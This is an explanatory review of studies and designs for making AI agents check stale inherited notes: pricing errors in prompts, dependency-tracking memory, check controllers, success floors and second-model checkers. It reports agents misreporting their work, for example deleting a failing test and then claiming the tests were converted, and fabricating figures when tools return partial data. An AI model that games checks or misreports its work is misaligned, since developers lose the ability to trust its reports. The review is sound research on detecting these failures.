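Logs from ordinary work cover many more kinds of task than a benchmark does. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined about 8,600 coding sessions for Transluce, an organisation that studies AI systems. Some came from SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions that developers had agreed to share, and the rest were Transluce's own. Zhang used a language model to look for cases where an agent presented its work as more complete or better verified than the transcript supported.

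Zhang found severe cases in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions and 0.1% of Transluce's. A case counted as severe if it was blatant and persistent or had serious consequences, such as damage that would be hard to undo. In one severe case, an agent deleted a failing test it couldn't convert to a new system, then said it had converted the tests.

These rates are much lower than in OverclaimBench, where 36% of all runs falsely claimed a full review. Zhang's figures exclude milder cases, and most coding sessions don't ask an agent to read a large collection of files in full. The rate can also vary greatly with the users, tasks and models involved. False reports may be rare in everyday coding but common in long reviews, which often produce the kind of summary that a later session inherits.

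Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied 20,574 sessions, including SWE-chat sessions, and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected or objected to something the agent had done. In 22.58% of these, the agent had misreported the state of its own work, for example by saying that a feature worked when the developer could see that it didn't. That is about 3,640 episodes, or roughly one for every six sessions, although some sessions contained several.

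Tang and colleagues' closest category to a skipped check is premature action, in which an agent acts before gathering enough information about the project. They identified it as a cause in 11.11% of all episodes, and in 41% of those where the agent misdiagnosed a technical problem. For instance, an agent might assume that old cached files caused a build failure and start fixing the wrong thing. The language model that assigned causes matched human experts 72% of the time, so these shares are approximate.

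Misreporting made up a growing share of episodes between February 2025 and April 2026, even as the overall rate of problems per message fell. However, sessions in command-line tools also became more common, and misreporting was more frequent there than in code editors. The share rose within each type of tool too, but not by a statistically significant amount, so the overall growth could partly reflect a change in which tools developers used.

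A session was also more likely to contain at least one problem if the previous session in the same project had one (51.9% versus 33.6%). Errors in inherited notes could contribute to this, but so could a difficult project or a developer who complains often. Tang and colleagues did not trace individual claims between sessions.

Neither study compared sessions where developers asked for speed with sessions where they didn't. SWE-chat includes the developers' messages, so researchers could look for such requests, but people may hurry an agent more on easy tasks or when a project is already going badly, which could skew the comparison. Errors that nobody noticed would be harder to find. Tang and colleagues counted only problems that prompted a developer to object, and a company that unknowingly relied on a stale note when it bought from vendor A would have no reason to object.

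## Designs that give checking its own price or budget

A company that runs the supplier agent usually can't retrain the model behind it, but it can change the prompt, the inherited notes and the surrounding software. Possible remedies range from adding one sentence to having a second model inspect the first one's work.

### A price for errors in the prompt

The instruction "be quick" discourages extra steps without specifying how bad a mistake would be. The smallest remedy is to state how much each extra step and each mistake will count against the agent. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) proposes something similar for ordinary questions. Most tests give no credit for "I don't know", so an unsure model scores better by guessing. Kalai and colleagues would add a *confidence target* to the prompt, which is an instruction to answer only if confidence is above a stated level,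 t, along with the penalty for a wrong answer.

The penalty follows from the target. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses x points. A model whose confidence is q can expect this score from answering:

q − (1 − q) × x

Answering and abstaining should be equally good when q equals t. Setting the score to zero at that point gives

x = t / (1 − t)

The penalty is 1 point for a target of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (The paper lists a penalty of 2 for 75%, but that penalty matches a target of about 67%.)

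The same reasoning works for checks, except that a guess earns its point only if it is right, while skipping a check saves points whether or not the earlier work is right. If a check deducts 1 point and always finds an error, a target of t corresponds to a penalty of 1/(1 − t) points per error. With a 90% target, an error counts as much as ten checks. For vendor B, the prompt could tell the agent that a wrong order counts as much as 200 checks, and that it should open the record behind a note unless it is at least 99.4% sure the note still holds. This threshold comes from the earlier example and allows for checks that miss an error.

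This could help an agent that underestimates the cost of an error or overestimates the cost of a check. But the agent would still have to estimate how likely a note is to be wrong, and models can be badly overconfident. A company that has audited its old notes could also include their error rate in the prompt, since probabilities in the prompt helped Qwen3-8B in the three-box game.

No test of such a line with stale notes has turned up, and tests of stated prices in other tasks have had mixed results. GPT-5.6 Sol adjusted its queries precisely to the payoffs in Malenfant's game, but small search agents kept searching even when each search lowered their score. *Scores Are Not Decisions* (2026) describes a test in which the model qwen-plus chose which tools to obtain for 67 tasks. The prompt gave the tools' costs and how heavily they would count. The model still did not manage its information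 gathering well, but the test used only one prompt, and better wording might have helped.

Training could make models more responsive to a stated target. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports that an earlier training method did not make models behave differently for different targets, and presents a new method intended to fix this. Both methods train models to choose between answering and abstaining, so a model trained this way might still not open a record when it should.

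### A description of what to check

A developer can also tell the agent which notes to check. The sentence about preferring limits worked well in Nakayashiki's experiments, but the form of such an instruction can matter as much as its content. *Plan Pointers and Record-Directive Form in Budgeted Verification of Inherited Agent Memory* tested this with agents that could open only one of six records. A priority field in the inherited notes either gave the important record's identifier, "memory_73", or described it as one that "could invalidate a direction you are not currently planning to take". Both versions were the same length and pointed to the same record.

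Across six models, agents chose this record in 1.7% of runs with no direction, 56.2% with the bare identifier and 91.2% with the description, a gap of 35 percentage points between the last two. On a second panel of nine models, that gap was only 7.2 points (95% interval 0.0 to 14.4), which did not meet the study's rule for declaring the description better.

Combining the two, which gives the agent both the reason and the exact record, was the worst option for some models. The table shows how often agents chose the important record. Each figure comes from 20 to 40 runs, and those in the last column come from later runs than most of the others.

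| Model | No direction | Identifier | Description | Description and identifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 3% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 5% | 15% | 100% | 3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 33% | 33% | 43% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 38% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 48% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Adding the identifier eliminated the description's effect on Opus 5 but made Haiku 4.5 follow the description every time. Small changes to the description also had large effects. When Nakayashiki changed its ending to "that is not currently in your plan", Opus 5 chose the record in 7 of 40 runs instead of all 40, while Fable 5 still chose it every time.

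Some models may distrust an unexplained command that they find among inherited notes. Consistent with this, adding "(set by the operator; follow it)" to the combined version brought Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 to 25 out of 25 and Fable 5 to 22 out of 25. But allowing two checks worked about as well, because the models used the second check on the record, and Nakayashiki does not claim to know the cause. A line that makes agents trust their notes would also help anyone who wanted to plant a false note, so developers should put such directions in the system prompt, where other agents can't write.

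Choosing the right record usually led to better decisions, but not for every model. In a follow-up where a newer record had withdrawn the old finding, the description raised the share of Opus 5's decisions that matched the current record by 100 percentage points. Fable 5.1 chose the record in 2 of 25 runs with the description, compared with 12 of 25 without it, and its share of matching decisions fell by 32 points. A developer who adds a description therefore needs to test its exact wording on the model they plan to use.

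### Notes that reopen when their evidence changes

A prompt can tell an agent to look for risky notes, but the agent still has to find them. The memory store could instead record what each conclusion depends on, so that new evidence automatically reopens the conclusion. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) built such a system, called Tether, in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*.

In one of the simulated histories, a software library passes verification. That result depends on a component the library uses and on the key that signed the component. Twenty-two sessions later, a user mentions that the key is no longer valid. The user doesn't mention the library, and the key isn't listed in the note recording that the library passed. An agent that retrieves only that note can't tell that anything is wrong.

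Tether adds a field to each verification result that lists the exact versions of everything the result depends on. The system fills in this field when it stores the result, because the relevant information is still in view then. Before an agent reads a passing result, Tether traces these dependencies through the whole store, without a model call. If any of them has failed or has a newer version, Tether shows the agent the result as unsettled.

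The agents in the test had to publish items that passed verification and hold back those that did not. They were all told to keep checks low, so the test shows how each kind of memory performs under some pressure to save effort. With a memory of plain facts, agents published 62% of the items that should have failed because of something they depended on. With Tether, they published 0.3% and made 37% fewer checks than agents that verified everything. Discarding every stored result after any failure was equally safe but needed 32% more checks than Tether. When the plain memory had enough room to show agents the entire store, they still published 25% of the failing items.

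Two existing memory systems, A-Mem and Graphiti, let through only about 9% of the failing items, because agents using them re-checked most items anyway. In another version of the test, which instructed agents to rely on memory, A-Mem let through 37% and Graphiti 26%. This comparison is unusually relevant to whether wording can make agents skip needed checks. But the two versions also differed in when the agents learned what depended on what, so the instruction may not explain the whole increase. "Rely on memory" is also a more direct request to skip checks than "be quick".

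Tether works only if it records the right links. When users mentioned the dependencies in a different session from the verification, agents published between 9.4% and 22.1% of the failing items. Tether can also cause unnecessary checks. It treats a result as unsettled when anything in the chain has a newer version, even if the old version is still fine. A successful re-check doesn't clear the warning, so the agent may repeat the same check each time it needs the result.

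Tether in its present form would not help with vendor B, because it reopens only passing results. The note about vendor B is a negative result, so it would stay in force after the company corrected the delivery report. Reopening only passing results makes sense if publishing a faulty item is much worse than holding back a good one, but a supplier agent can lose money from both errors. Extending the links to negative results looks simple, though it would produce more checks.

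*TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) handles the case where an agent leaves a team and returns after the others have changed the plan. For example, a travel itinerary may still name a hotel the team has since replaced. TRACE first removes notes that a newer record explicitly replaces. It then checks for less obvious conflicts, such as a new destination that makes a saved train recommendation useless, by listing events that might affect each note and examining each pair of note and event more carefully. The returning agent receives only the notes that pass. If these don't cover its outstanding duties, TRACE resets or blocks its return.

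On a test with equal numbers of valid and outdated situations, TRACE made available 92.6% to 98.3% of the valid information and rejected 98.4% to 99.5% of the outdated information. Restoring the agent's whole old memory failed completely when the information was outdated, as did clearing the memory when the information was still valid. On a harder test of implied changes, TRACE was 18.5 to 27.5 percentage points more accurate than the best of five simpler methods, depending on the model.

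These improvements require more tokens. On the test of implied changes, TRACE used about 500,000 tokens per episode, 2.3 times as many as the simpler methods. A rival system that updates its notes as new information arrives was much more accurate on a subset of this test (80.6% against 58.9%) but used four times as many tokens as TRACE. When newer records explicitly replaced old ones, TRACE had no consistent advantage. The correction to vendor B's delivery report is explicit, so a simpler system could flag the note if it kept the link between the two records.

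### Software that chooses the checks

The software around the model can also control when the agent can check something. One reason to try this is that the same prompt change can affect models very differently. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared several settings that differed only in the prompt. Switching from one of these settings to another cut Qwen3-4B's tool calls from 2,002 to 83 and raised its accuracy from 76.1% to 83.6%. The same switch cut a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's calls from 1,243 to 347, but lowered its accuracy from 77.8% to 67.6%. Sun and colleagues also found that models already have some internal information about whether a call is necessary, which software could use to block only the unnecessary calls.

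AMV-Guard, which Wang and colleagues describe in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, takes the stakes into account. Before an agent takes an action with outside consequences, it lists the memories the action relies on and estimates how likely each is to be wrong. It then decides whether to allow the action, stop it or run a check first. A remembered address might be good enough for posting routine documents but need a check before the agent ships something valuable.

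Suppose an agent's memory has an 8% chance of being wrong, a check costs $2 and gives the right answer 90% of the time, and declining to act costs $50. The agent should act without checking if an error would cost less than about $142, and check first if it would cost between $142 and about $4,975. Above that, a check is worth nothing and the agent should simply decline, because acting would be too risky even if the check found no error.

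The main test had 640 cases, each run three times. The fixed policy in the table had the same information as AMV-Guard but did not adapt its checks as results came in.

| Policy | Average checking cost | Harmful actions approved | Cases with an approved action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always act | 0 | 66.7% | 100% |
| Check everything | 1.98 | 23.7% | 62.7% |
| Fixed policy | 1.84 | 0% | 38.8% |
| AMV-Guard | 1.22 | 0% | 44.2% |

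AMV-Guard spent 34% less on checks than the fixed policy and approved every safe action. Some harmful actions got through even when everything was checked, probably because some of the test's checks were unreliable and some facts could not be checked. Two thirds of the original actions in this test were harmful, which must be far more than in ordinary work. In a second test environment, a simplified version spent 21.3% less on checks but blocked a few more safe actions and completed slightly fewer tasks.

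A controller can also ration searches while the agent is still working. Fang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Budget Control for LLM Search Agents*, give each possible next action a score:

score = max(0, expected progress + structural signals − budget penalty) / cost

The agent can search, break the question into parts, or answer. The structural signals include signs that it is repeating steps without progress or is about to answer too early. The budget penalty discourages further searching as the budget runs low, but separate rules stop the agent from answering complex questions before it has searched enough. These rules are much like a protected minimum of checks.

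With Qwen3-32B and a limit of two tool calls, the controller averaged 0.52 on a measure of answer quality across four sets of questions, compared with 0.41 for a basic search method. It also took 27% less time. Without the budget penalty, its average fell to 0.38. Another comparison in the same paper shows smaller gains over the basic method, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Rival methods often did better when budgets were larger. Fang and colleagues tested searches for new facts, not checks of old ones. A controller for inherited notes would need a different way to estimate progress, because successfully checking a correct note brings the agent no closer to an answer.

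*From Lossy to Verified* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents TierMem, a system for deciding when an agent should go back from a summary to the original conversation. This matters because a summary might turn "severe peanut allergy" into "dietary preferences", which is useless to someone asking whether a snack is safe. A small model, the router, reads the question and the retrieved summaries, and opens the original pages if the summaries seem insufficient.

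TierMem answered 85.1% of questions correctly on a test of long conversations, compared with 87.3% for a version that always read the originals and 75.5% for one that used only summaries. It used 54.1% fewer input tokens than the version that always read the originals, or about 46% fewer including the router's input. Without links from summaries to originals, accuracy on the questions that the router sent to the originals fell from 81.7% to 77.5%.

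The router caught only 71.7% of the questions that needed the originals. It also checks whether a summary has enough detail, not whether it is still true. The note that vendor B is barred for late deliveries seems to contain everything the agent needs, so a router like this might never open the report.

The timing of checks can matter more than their number. In *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), a coding agent solved 76.6% of its tasks when a verifier compared possible actions only as the agent was finishing, which affected 4% of steps. It solved 75.0% when the verifier did so every five steps, which affected 21% of steps. The difference is small, but the extra checks brought no benefit. Checking only at the end still cost 1.29 times as much as running the agent without a verifier. Finishing is a natural time to check code, but a supplier agent should check its exclusions before it compares quotations,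 or it may have to start again.

A complex controller isn't always better than a simple rule. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) models a system whose tools may have become unreliable without anyone noticing. Knowing whether they have doesn't help if the same amount of checking is best either way. The same would apply to inherited notes. If opening vendor B's report is worthwhile at both a 2% and a 20% risk of error, a controller that distinguishes between those risks adds overhead without improving the decision.

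### A floor under the success rate

A controller with a poorly chosen target can remove useful checks, however clever its software is. Weinberger and Hozez propose minimising cost subject to a *success floor*, a minimum acceptable chance of success. At each step, their controller would estimate the remaining cost and the chance of success for each possible action, such as lowering the effort setting, gathering more evidence or stopping. It would then choose the lowest-cost action that meets the floor, which would be based on the ordinary agent's success rate on comparable tasks.

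Some fixed rules would limit the choices further. The controller could block the agent from rerunning a test that has passed if the agent has edited nothing since. When the specification is ambiguous, it could also require the agent to look for evidence in the repository before stopping early. Weinberger and Hozez have not tested the controller, but these rules address the redundant test runs and the unopened requirements file in their experiments.

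A penalty on cost, unlike a floor on success, always lets a large enough saving make up for more failures. Suppose there are three versions of the supplier agent, each scored by its success rate minus λ for every dollar spent.

| Version | Cost per order | Correct orders | Score if λ = 0.02 | Score if λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts its notes | $1 | 92.0% | 0.900 | 0.870 |
| Checks vendor B | $3 | 99.2% | 0.932 | 0.842 |
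| Checks vendor B and repeats old checks | $9 | 99.2% | 0.812 | 0.542 |

The agent that checks vendor B scores best with the smaller λ, and the agent that trusts its notes scores best with the larger one. Requiring at least 98% of orders to be correct rules out the agent that trusts its notes. The cheaper of the remaining two is the agent that checks vendor B, so this floor keeps that check and removes the repeated ones. A developer could get the same result from a penalty by choosing the right λ, but would have to choose it again whenever prices or tasks changed. With a floor, the controller in effect adjusts λ until enough orders are correct.

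TierMem's training reward subtracts a penalty for opening the originals and a further penalty for opening them unnecessarily. The resulting router achieved savings but lost 2.2 percentage points of accuracy. That loss may be acceptable for casual questions, but a minimum accuracy requirement of 87% would have ruled the router out.

An agent can skip an important check with little effect on its average success rate. If a tenth of all tasks depend on a note like the one about vendor B, skipping that check lowers the overall success rate by only 0.72 points, so a floor that allowed a two-point drop would let the agent skip it every time. Weinberger and Hozez would therefore set separate floors for different kinds of task. But if the ordinary agent succeeds 95% of the time, confirming that a cheaper version is no more than two points worse would take about 1,500 runs of each version for every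 kind of task.

A floor based on the ordinary agent also preserves that agent's weaknesses. Nakayashiki's agents usually followed a stale prohibition when they chose their own checks, so a cheaper agent could match them while almost never opening the critical record. The company would have to set the floor above the ordinary agent's current performance, using tasks where it knows which notes are stale.

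### A second model that checks the first

The largest change is to add a separate checker. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) tested one in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*. They gave four models 30 tasks involving files, databases and web requests, and introduced tool faults such as refused access, timeouts and incomplete data. In one run, an agent received half the rows of a sales table and confidently reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of the correct $48,750.

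The checker, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was a stronger model than any of the agents. After a tool returned an error, the checker reviewed each later step and could send the agent advice up to five times. Before the agent submitted its final answer, ordinary code checked whether the main figures appeared in any tool's output and recalculated simple totals. The checker then judged only whether the agent had answered the right question. If an answer failed, the agent could revise it once.

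Across 2,100 runs with a planned fault, the share of correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%, and the share of invented or unsupported answers fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. The checker averaged 6.4 extra model calls per run, while the agent took about 11 steps.

The code was important. An earlier version only asked the checker whether an answer looked fabricated, and it rejected 39 correct answers and 46 wrong ones. Even the final version made some good answers worse. With the checker, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave fewer unsupported answers, but its share of correct answers fell by 5.7 percentage points.

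The checker helped least with the errors that most resemble a stale note. When a tool returned incomplete data without an error, agents gave unsupported answers in 38.3% of runs without the checker and 32.1% with it. In 224 of 324 such runs, the checker never acted, because nothing had visibly gone wrong. The code couldn't help much either, since a total calculated from half the rows still matches the rows the agent received. A stale note about vendor B would probably go undetected for the same reasons. To catch it, the checker would need a rule requiring it to open the records behind inherited notes, even when no tool had failed.

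The same study includes two cheaper changes that can be compared with the checker. A short instruction never to invent data lowered unsupported answers from 17.3% to 13.7%, but did not help when data was incomplete. Removing the agents' written reasoning raised unsupported answers to 25.6% without changing the share of correct answers. This suggests that cutting reasoning to save tokens can make agents more likely to accept bad data, and that doing so while paying for a checker could waste part of the money.

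*How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) provides a way to decide whether a more expensive set-up is worth buying. Its net value is

V × extra correct results + L × wrong results avoided − extra cost

If a correct result is worth $5 and a wrong one that passes as correct loses $100, then based on Kaynar and colleagues' figures, their checker is worth about $7 per run with a fault. If only one run in twenty has a fault, that averages about 35 cents per run, not counting any effect on the other nineteen. A checker's value therefore depends heavily on how often faults occur, as well as on how well it catches errors.

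### A sample instruction

The following instruction for the supplier agent combines several of these ideas. It is an illustration, and nobody has tested it.

> Work economically, but a wrong order costs us about $400 and opening a record usually costs about $2. About 8 in 100 inherited notes are out of date. Before comparing quotations, find the inherited notes that could change which supplier you choose, including notes that rule a supplier out. Open the latest record behind each one, starting where a mistake would cost most. Do not check notes that could not affect the order, or repeat a check unless something it depends on has changed. Stop when you have made these checks and compared the remaining suppliers. In your report, list each record you opened and its date, and any note you relied on without checking.

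With the invented prices from earlier, an agent that followed this would open vendor B's delivery report and vendor C's safety test, and confirm vendor A's stock and price. These checks would cost $14 and prevent an expected loss of $54. The agent would skip vendor A's address, which it had confirmed a minute before. If the agent reported its work honestly, the final list would show the next session which notes still needed a check.

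If hundreds of stored notes were relevant, the agent would also need a budget for checking and a rule for what to do when the budget ran out, such as asking a person before placing a large order. The company should test the wording on its own model, using notes known to be stale to see whether the agent makes the checks it needs, and notes known to be correct to see how much of the budget it uses on checks that change nothing.
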